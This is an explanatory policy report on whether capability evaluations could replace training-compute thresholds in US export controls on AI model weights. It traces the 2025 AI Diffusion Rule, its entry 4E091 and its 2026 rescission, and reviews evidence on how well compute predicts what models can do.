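# Whether capability evaluations can replace compute thresholds in AI export controls

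## How export controls pick out what needs a license

An export control is a legal duty to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on most items that have both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover items such as thermal cameras, depleted uranium and advanced computer chips. AI models are a recent and unsettled addition. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that selected models by the amount of computation used to train them, but it never enforced the rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two models by name because of what they could do.

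In both cases, a licensing official must determine whether a model needs a license before it leaves the country or reaches a foreign person. Whether BIS should then grant the license is a separate question, with its own review policies. To determine whether a license is needed, someone has to set a threshold in advance and choose what to base it on.

### Lists and end uses

According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's obligations depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. US law uses these facts in two different ways.

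A list-based control starts with the item being exported. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). As BIS's *Classify your item* explains, the first character is a digit for the broad category, the second is a letter for the type of product, and the last three digits identify the entry. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An exporter who finds the item in an entry looks up the entry's reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and then checks them against a chart of countries. If the cell for the destination has an X, the exporter needs a license unless one of several standing exceptions applies. Anything subject to the EAR that fits no entry is classified as EAR99 and in most situations can be exported without a license.

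A technical parameter usually determines whether an item falls under an entry, and some parameters are very simple. One criterion in the camera rules that GovInfo (2022) published is a maximum frame rate of 9 hertz, or nine images a second, or less. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, a reprint of one of the EAR's lists, has an entry for shipments of more than 1,000 kilograms of uranium with less than 0.711 percent of the isotope U-235, when the uranium forms part of products such as X-ray shielding. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent U-235, so the threshold simply defines "depleted". A manufacturer can read the frame rate off a data sheet, and a laboratory test and a scale can establish whether the uranium meets the entry's limits.

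An end-use or end-user control depends on how an item will be used or who will use it. The clearest example is BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, which requires a license to send certain listed items to China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua or Venezuela if the exporter knows that they are meant for a military use or a military user. For Russia and Belarus, the rule covers any item subject to the EAR. Exporters can't rely on a technical threshold to tell whether they need a license, because the same part can require a license for one customer and not for another. Under the rule, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that an item is meant for a military use or user, and BIS (2024) warns that officials can infer knowledge from a person's willful avoidance of the facts. BIS publishes lists of known military users, but they are not exhaustive,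 so a customer who isn't listed may still be a military user.

The two kinds of control often work together. The uranium entry above is on the list for the military end-use rule, which applies to it only when the buyer is military. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a newer end-use rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, includes a numerical threshold. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data center will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. That is roughly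 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which score a little under 16,000 each.

The same rule deleted entry 4E091, the only entry written for AI model weights, so the list is little help to an official classifying a private AI model in December 2026. A license requirement would have to come from the destination, the recipient, the use, or a letter from BIS to the company.

### Who does the classifying

Exporters usually classify their own items before any official does, and often no official ever does. BIS tells them that they may do this "without BIS assistance". An exporter that picks the wrong entry in good faith and ships without a required license has still broken the rules.

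A company that is unsure how its product is classified has a right to an official classification from BIS. BIS expects the request to recommend an entry and justify it from the product's technical parameters, or to identify the ambiguities that prevented a recommendation. A company can also ask whether a particular sale needs a license or is likely to get one, but BIS's answer does not commit it to issuing the license.

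Because exporters classify their own products, a compliance lawyer at an AI company will be the first to apply a control to a new model, perhaps months before release and with nobody from the government present. A parameter that only a government laboratory can measure would fit badly into this system.

BIS can also impose a license requirement without using the list or the general rules, by sending one company an "is-informed" letter that stated transactions now need a license. In each letter, BIS specifies which items or activities are covered, how it will review applications, and how to apply. Ignoring the letter carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as violating any other license requirement. BIS can act quickly under the military end-use rule, which lets an official give the notice orally and follow it in writing within two working days, and requires a company whose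 shipment is already on its way to stop until it has a license.

BIS has sent such letters before, including to Nvidia in 2025 about chip sales to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that the June 2026 order was most likely one as well, though far broader than usual. The letters are useful to the government because it can act on a danger without first defining it. But they are private, so another company with a similar model can't learn from them where the line is, or whether there is one.

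### What counts as an export

Under the EAR definitions in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a company exports technology or source code when it sends it abroad, and also when it releases it to a foreign person inside the United States. The second case is called a "deemed export", and it counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. For example, releasing source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada.

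The definition leaves out object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. Whether an AI model counts as technology, source code or object code can therefore decide whether a company needs licenses for its own staff. BIS put its 2025 entry for model weights in the technology group. A foreign direct product rule also extends US controls to some items that foreign companies make abroad with US technology or equipment.

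Published material mostly falls outside the EAR. Under the federal regulations (eCFR, *Published*), technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including on an open website. Officials have made exceptions where they thought the danger warranted them, for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Under BIS's steps, exporters check whether an item is published before they classify it. On the ordinary reading, a company that posts a model for anyone to download has therefore taken it out of the EAR before anyone checks it against a threshold.

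For AI, this leaves awkward cases with both published and unpublished models. Once a developer publishes a model, it loses control of the copies, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. When a developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, customers abroad get "access to capability rather than possession of technology", as Reddie (2026) puts it in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

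### What a good parameter has to do

A control parameter should do three things. First, it should let an exporter know in advance whether an item is controlled. Exporters classify their own items, and it is hard to justify penalizing them for crossing a line that a careful company could not have found. Second, it should let an official check the exporter's answer, ideally from evidence that the exporter does not entirely control. Third, it should separate dangerous items from harmless ones, because otherwise the government burdens harmless trade or lets dangerous items through.

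A camera's frame rate meets the first two criteria well. How well it meets the third depends on whether slow cameras really are less useful to an army, and answering that requires knowing how armies use cameras. In the chip rule of November 2026, a chip count alone would have caught commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers and posts for social media users and can use a great many chips. BIS saw no comparable threat in these systems, so it added a test of purpose that exempts computing power used for them. The test makes the control more accurate but harder to check, because somebody now has to establish what the chips are doing.

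For an AI model there are two main candidates for the parameter. Both are ways of sorting the same underlying item.

The item is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware and software, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Developers of "closed-weight" models keep the weights private, while developers of "open-weight" models publish them. The number of weights is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

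Training compute is the total number of mathematical operations used to produce those weights. The 2025 rule set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Training compute is like the number of hours of lessons a learner driver has taken. The hours are easy to log, and people with more of them generally drive better, but some are safe after twenty hours and others are still dangerous after sixty.

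Compute has the great merit that a developer can work it out before training begins. For a standard model a common rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens of training text),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens of text comes to 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the line. An official can come at the same figure from the other side, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time that they ran. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26. Chips leave invoices and electricity bills. If the two estimates are far apart, the official has something to ask about.

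A capability evaluation tests what the finished model can do, for instance whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software and write a working attack. It measures what people care about directly, but the result can depend on who runs the test, when they run it, and which tasks they choose. A capability threshold is a legal line drawn at some result in such a test. A company that would need a license if its model reached that line would rather the model did badly.

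Compute is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for risk. It measures what went into training a model, while a government concerned about cyberattacks or biological weapons needs to know what the model can do. Capability is closer to the risk but harder to define and prove. For example, "able to exploit software flaws" leaves open whether the flaws are old or new, whether they are in toy programs or well-defended networks, and how many attempts the model gets. The result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, retries and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Two honest laboratories could test the same weights and report different results, so an exporter could not be sure in advance whether it needed a license.

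A regulator can make a capability threshold much more definite by fixing the test, the tools and the number of attempts, but the threshold then measures something narrower. Tracking risk closely is also of little use by itself if nobody can verify the result. Another option is to set no threshold for models at all. BIS moved in that direction in November 2026, when it removed the entry for model weights and tightened its controls on chips in the same document.

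For anyone writing or judging a capability-based control, the text of the 2025 rule is a good place to start, because it contains the compute threshold that any replacement has to beat. The next step is to review the evidence on whether compute still tracks what models can do. If it tracks poorly, the drafter has to define a capability in words a court could apply and find a way to measure it precisely enough to decide a license. The drafter then needs to test whether companies could get around either kind of threshold and whether an inspector could check compliance. It makes sense to decide whether the license should cover the weights, remote access to the model, or publication only after that. The June 2026 order is the only case in which the US government has tried something similar on live models. The drafter can use that experience to decide whether to combine compute and capability,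 and how often to change the threshold.

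## The 2025 US rule that defined controlled models by training compute

The United States first put AI models on its control list through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of its 41 pages deal with advanced chips, particularly how many each country could buy. A much shorter part added entry 4E091, for model weights.

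BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which can take effect before the public has commented. It took effect on January 13, and exporters had until May 15 to comply. The Federal Register record for Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lists 67 public comments. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule. Nobody knows how Entry 4E091 would have worked in practice, so it is useful mainly as an example of drafting.

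### How the entry counted operations

The entry's one-line heading is "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" BIS put everything else in notes underneath. Parameters are any values the model learns in training, which in practice means its weights.

Law firms differed on whether a model had to reach 10^26 operations or exceed them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gave the threshold as "more than" 10^26, while an article in the National Law Review gave it as "10^26 or more". Both versions come from BIS, which mostly wrote "more than" in the preamble, the long explanation printed before the legal text, but "or more" in the entry itself. The entry amends the regulations, so a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations met the threshold. The difference hardly matters, because a developer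 is unlikely to use exactly that number.

BIS counted the mathematical operations in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. It did not count operations used to collect and clean the training data. BIS gave the example of a single layer in which every input connects to every output. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so N weights require 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, requires another 4N. The total is 6N operations for each piece of training data, or 6ND for D pieces. For a language model the pieces are tokens, which gives the rule of thumb from the previous section.

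Here is the formula applied to four invented models:

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations counted | Entry 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion weights | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Outside |
| 1 trillion weights | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Inside |
| 1 trillion weights, a tenth active at a time | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Outside |
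| 400 billion weights, with 12% of the text from a larger private model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 1.06 × 10^26 | Inside |

The third model is a "mixture of experts", a common design that sends each token through only some of the weights. BIS did not mention such models in its notes, and its one example is a layer that uses all of its weights. But the entry counts operations, so N has to be the number of weights active for each token. Two models with the same number of weights and the same training text can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

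The formula is also only an approximation. It leaves out the step in which a language model compares tokens with one another, which takes more computation as texts get longer. BIS asked for "all relevant operations", so a developer near the threshold would have needed a fuller count. The notes don't mention reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. The computation used to generate those attempts probably counted, since BIS included all steps of later training, but a careful company would have wanted to check with BIS.

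The fourth model illustrates how BIS treated training on another model's output. A small model trained on a larger model's output gains much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under the notes, if more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it.

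Suppose the other model has 700 billion weights and trained on 16 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and generating 1.8 trillion tokens of text took roughly 0.25 × 10^25 more. Adding the smaller model's own 3.6 × 10^25 brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26, so the smaller model needs a license, although neither training run reached the threshold by itself. If the share of generated text had been 9 percent, the count would have been 3.6 × 10^25.

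BIS limited how much a developer had to add to the sum. A developer who had used several private models as teachers had to add the training operations of only the one with the most, and never had to count the same operation twice. Variants of one model, such as copies saved at different points in training, counted as a single teacher, so a company could not stay under ten percent by splitting its generated text among them. These provisions are sensible, but they give up some of the simplicity of measuring compute, because an official applying the ten-percent test has to know where the training text came from and cannot learn that from chips or electricity bills.

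### Why BIS chose compute

BIS wanted to keep the most advanced models away from hostile militaries, intelligence services and terrorists, who might use them to develop weapons, attack computer networks or carry out mass surveillance. It controlled the weights because a model produces nonsense without them, while its design and the code around it are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Someone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily.

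BIS then needed a way to identify the most advanced models, and it called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its number of weights and the amount of data and compute used to train it. BIS found a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture", though researchers disagreed about whether adding weights or data helped more. It added that developers set a compute budget at the start of training.

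The condition about architecture (the model's internal design) matters a great deal because developers constantly change their designs and training methods, and a legal threshold has to hold across those changes. BIS acknowledged this elsewhere in the preamble, where it attributed the lead of closed models over open ones partly to private algorithmic advances that got more capability from the same compute. BIS did not present evidence of how much this weakens compute as a proxy for capability, but it accepted that better measures might emerge and promised to consider them.

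BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. First, companies were already storing models trained with fewer operations worldwide, and foreign developers offered such models too, so requiring a license for them would have achieved little. Second, government technical experts agreed that the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security. BIS published no test results to support this forecast. The threshold seems to reflect how much compute the most advanced models used in January 2025 at least as much as it reflects a level of danger.

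BIS expected advanced AI models to require more computing power over time. The chip part of the rule let an approved data-center company install up to 633 million units of processing performance in a given country at the start of 2025, and eight times as much, 5.06 billion, in 2027. BIS chose these limits to stay about a year behind what the most advanced models would need. It set no such schedule for the model threshold, which could rise without a new rule only if open-weight models improved.

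### Open-weight models and the moving line

The rule exempted open-weight models. Published technology mostly falls outside the EAR, but BIS also gave policy reasons for the exemption. It knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. Small companies were building products on open-weight models, including many of the leading translation tools, and independent researchers were using them to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

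Many companies download a published model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS exempted these models too, as long as the extra training stayed within an allowance. In the preamble, the allowance is 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever is higher. In the entry, the first figure is 2.5 × 10^25. Unlike the discrepancy over "more than", this one could have affected a company in practice. If the 25 percent means a quarter of the published model's own training compute, a company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained on 8 × 10^25 was exempt under the entry, but would have concluded from the preamble that it needed a license.

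A model that exceeded the allowance was controlled only if its total training compute also reached 10^26 operations. For example, 3 × 10^25 operations of private training would bring a published model that started at 9 × 10^25 under control, because the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. With the same private training, a model that started at 5 × 10^25 would reach only 8 × 10^25 and would not be controlled.

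The entry also doesn't make clear what the 25 percent is a percentage of. It refers to the operations "defined in Note 2", but BIS wrote two numbered sets of notes, each with its own Note 2. One defines an operation, and the other, described below, lets the threshold rise as open-weight models improve. The latter reading fits better, since 2.5 × 10^25 is a quarter of 10^26 and the allowance would then grow with the threshold.

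BIS promised in the preamble not to require a license for closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model, because a hostile government would have no reason to steal a model when it could download a better one. The Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, would determine which models were less powerful. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

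That sounds like a capability test of each closed model, but the entry works differently. Under its Note 2, the comparison goes like this:

1. Find the most advanced published model, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
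3. Release any closed model that used fewer operations than that.

In effect, the threshold was the larger of 10^26 and the estimate from step 2. The summary in AGORA's archive copy of the legal text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), describes the threshold as "adjustable". The adjustment had no effect in January 2025 because BIS knew of no published model that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The rule made no distinction by the developer's nationality, so a Chinese developer could have raised the US threshold by publishing a strong enough model.

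Suppose someone publishes a model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations, and the best published methods could match its scores with 2 × 10^26. The threshold rises to 2 × 10^26. Closed models are not tested, so whether they need a license depends on their training compute. A closed model trained on 1.5 × 10^26 operations no longer needs a license, even if a secret technique has made it better than the published model. Another closed model, trained on 2.5 × 10^26, still needs one even if its training went badly and it is worse than the published model.

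The compute rule already needed a capability comparison, but only to set the threshold. The government can do this comparison once for everyone, using models that outsiders can download and retest, and exporters only have to count training operations. A company also gains nothing by deliberately underperforming on a test, because its own scores do not determine whether its model is controlled.

The weak point is the estimate in step 2. BIS named no benchmarks and gave no weights for combining them. The provision on classification requests refers to an "average" of benchmarks where the entry has an "aggregate", and it is unclear whether the two mean the same thing. Widely used benchmarks also mostly measure general ability, so a model could lead on them without being the best at finding software flaws. Even with agreed scores, someone would have had to estimate how much compute it would take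 to train a model that nobody had trained, using methods scattered across the research literature.

Exporters could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, "should such opinions have been published", or ask BIS to classify them. BIS also provided that the number of operations should not fall as algorithms improved. Otherwise, a better published method would have lowered the estimate, and a model lawfully exported in March might have needed a license by June.

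### Where the weights could go

Exporting a model that met the entry required a license for every destination. BIS was unusually strict because a leak could not be reversed, and a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once could keep the model's full abilities. In one passage of the preamble, BIS applied a presumption of denial to every application, meaning that officials would refuse a license unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. In the legal text, however, BIS applied the presumption only to recipients that had their headquarters, or their parent company's headquarters, outside a list of trusted places.

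The list had 18 members besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Poland, Israel and India were not on it.

An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization allowed most transfers to companies from the listed places without a license. It covered weights sent to such a company at home or in a third country, other than Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, if the facility storing them met BIS's security standards. An American developer could thus have kept its weights in a Japanese company's data center in Brazil without a license, but would have needed one to keep them in a Brazilian company's data center there.

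In the text that AGORA reproduces, the security standards required operators to keep the weights on machines that held no other organization's data and to limit how fast information could leave through each interface to the weights. If someone could have extracted the weights through an interface within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. Data centers also had to vet staff who could enter unescorted.

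The rule required no license in two common situations. BIS exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed places, so a laboratory in San Francisco could let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights. BIS also put no new restrictions on using a model remotely, through an app or a programming interface, because it wanted foreign customers to benefit from the models while the weights stayed in secure places.

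A control on American weights alone would not have covered models trained abroad, so BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. It covered a model trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips or servers that were subject to the EAR. A French company that trained a model past the threshold on Nvidia chips would have needed an American license, or an exception, to send the weights to India, even if it had finished the training on other hardware. BIS believed that nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. The rule would not have applied to a foreign developer who trained a model entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction.

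Cloud computing posed a harder problem because BIS had taken the view since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent American chips, train a model on them and take the weights home. Sending the weights home was certainly an export, even though BIS could not easily treat the rental as one.

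The rule added a "red flag", a warning sign that exporters have to look into, for cloud companies that help train a 4E091 model for a customer headquartered outside the listed places. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the company had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A company that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding a violation. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argues that this in effect restricted training models for Chinese customers in the cloud, and that the loophole allowing such training seemed to reopen when the Commerce Department dropped the rule.

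The warning sign depended on compute, and a capability threshold would be hard to use in its place. When a cloud company signs a contract, it knows how many chips the customer is renting and for how long, so it can work out whether they could perform 10^26 operations, but it cannot test a model that does not exist yet. BIS used the same definition in the chip part of the rule, where foreign buyers using the exception had to promise not to rent out their chips to companies from outside the list for training 4E091 models. A drafter who replaces the compute threshold for finished models would still need something like it for these duties, which apply before a model is trained.

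### The end of the rule

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told the bureau's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department said it would publish a formal notice and that a replacement rule would follow.

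In its press release, BIS objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Morrison Foerster also describes protests from industry and from US allies and partners. These objections are mostly about the country tiers and the licensing burden. None of them is an objection to measuring models by compute, so the repeal is weak evidence about whether the 10^26 threshold would have worked.

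BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists one on chips used to train AI models, one on preventing the diversion of chips, and one on China's own advanced chips. BIS issued nothing to replace the controls on model weights.

The rule stayed in the regulations for the next 18 months. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda included an item to rescind it, but CustomsMobile's copy of the EAR, last checked for updates on August 26, 2026, still had a paragraph that the rule had added on license applications for AI chips. A company that sent the weights of a large closed model to India in that period formally needed a license, but in practice it was relying on an instruction to enforcement officials, which the department could have withdrawn without changing the regulations. Some of the rule's text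 restated older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear whether those parts still applied.

BIS formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, through its regulation on chips and remote computing. It removed entry 4E091 and several license exceptions. BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule: an exception for companies that make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

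No list entry has replaced the control on weights. The November 2026 provisions limit who can get the computing power to train a model, but do not cover the export of existing weights. Apart from the June 2026 order against two named models, BIS has not announced a way to identify models whose weights need a license.

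## How well training compute tracks what a model can do

BIS expected models trained with 10^26 operations or more to be more dangerous than models trained with fewer. That is right only if more compute makes a model better at predicting text, and a model that predicts text better can do more. Both tend to be true, but developers keep finding ways to weaken both relationships.

### The case for compute

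A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score these predictions. They show the model "I really like", look up the probability it gives to the right next word, "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and 0.9 scores 0.11. The average over many tokens is the model's "loss", or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

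Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, and researchers call the formulas for this scaling laws. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. No amount of training removes the 1.69, but the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, more compute usually means a lower loss. It also matters how the developer divides the compute between weights and text:

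| Weights | Training tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.820 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.801 |
| 4 trillion | 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.825 |

The last model uses more than three times as much compute as the first but predicts text slightly worse, because it is too big for the amount of text it was trained on. These models are far larger than the ones used to derive the formula, so the exact values mean little. Competent developers avoid this mistake, so compute tracks loss fairly well among the large models of any one period.

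AI governance researcher Lennart Heim makes the best-known defense of compute thresholds in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), which he later expanded with Leonie Koessler. He argues that compute rises with capability, and that a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule will generally end up with a weaker and therefore safer model. A training run of 10^26 operations also costs about ten times as much as a run of 10^25, so a high threshold does not affect startups and universities.

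And because developers know the figure before they start, they can secure their computers against theft before there are any weights to steal.

Heim, like BIS, said that training compute tracks capability on the condition that the architecture and algorithm stay the same. In April 2024 no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, so nobody could yet compare models above that threshold with models below it.

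Loss predicts capability less reliably than compute predicts loss. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a later law review article by Heim and three co-authors, describes early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 that scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores jumped. The loss curve was smooth, so a regulator tracking only loss would not have seen the jump.

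### Better algorithms and better data

A developer can reach the same loss with less compute by improving the model's design or training method, or by removing junk from the training text. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5 times a year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reports a somewhat faster rate from the research group Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed for a given loss was falling about threefold a year.

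In a more recent experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of better data and better training recipes. They chose one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

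That is slower than the other estimates, but the experiment may understate progress at the frontier. Its largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the 2025 threshold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help little in small runs but a lot in large ones. The experiment also used public recipes and text, while the leading companies keep their best methods private.

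The startup Magic reports a much larger gain in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It says it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the operations. The run took around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and cost about $500,000. Magic then scaled up tenfold, to about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, and reports beating every openly available base model at predicting text. On this measure, a model at a sixtieth of the 2025 threshold was therefore better than anything BIS had exempted as published. The comparison covers only text prediction, before the later training that makes a model useful for work.

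### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on the output of a better one. This takes less compute than reaching the same ability from scratch, because the weaker model only has to imitate good answers that the stronger model can already produce.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba. After training by trial and error on reasoning problems, the model solved 47 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. It solved 73 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the much larger R1 model.

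Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations to pretrain the student. If each example was 5,000 tokens long, one pass of imitation training over the examples added about 8 × 10^20 operations, or a few hundredths of one percent.

This matters for the drafting of entry 4E091. A private laboratory that repeated DeepSeek's experiment would have fallen hundreds of times short of the ten-percent mark above which BIS counted a private teacher's compute. The provision covered a company that pretrained a model largely on another model's text, and missed the cheaper method that had produced a big gain in the very month BIS published the rule. (How a company might do this on purpose, to get around a control, is a matter for the discussion of evasion.)

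### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Since late 2024, developers have also put a lot of effort into reinforcement learning after pretraining. This training can make a model far more capable without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

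The pattern seems to hold across several years of OpenAI's models. OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found little difference in them between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. His *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also credits reasoning models for the faster progress it found on three of four capability measures.

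The difference between o3 and GPT-4o shows that capability can't be predicted from pretraining compute alone, which is what most published estimates of "training compute" include. But reinforcement learning uses compute too, and BIS counted all later training toward its 10^26 threshold. If o3 took far more total compute than GPT-4o, the comparison is evidence against pretraining loss as a measure of capability, but little evidence against total training compute. OpenAI has not published the figures that would show whether it did.

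4E091 did not count the compute spent when somebody uses the model. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a task many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of writing a working attack on some program each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − 0.95^k. Ten attempts give 40 percent and fifty give 92 percent, with the same weights and the same training compute.

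A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts at a real task are rarely independent, and repeated attempts usually help less than they would if they were. They also help only if there is an easy way to recognize success. For an attack on software, this is often possible by running the attack.

### The drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026

The most recent evidence on the pace of AI progress is *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The paper fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses OpenAI released for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

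A fall of 0.156 means that the typical probability a model gives to the right next token rises by about 17 percent, for example from 0.50 to 0.58. At the old rate, it rose by about 2 percent a year.

The size of the jump depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from a Swedish news site, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

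OpenAI plotted loss against dates, so the chart doesn't show what caused the drop, which is what matters most for a compute threshold. Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against training operations, which would also help anyone drafting an export control. Compute is tracking progress as it should if the drop came from OpenAI using much more of it for pretraining. But if the company found better methods, the amount of compute behind a given ability is now falling much faster than threefold a year.

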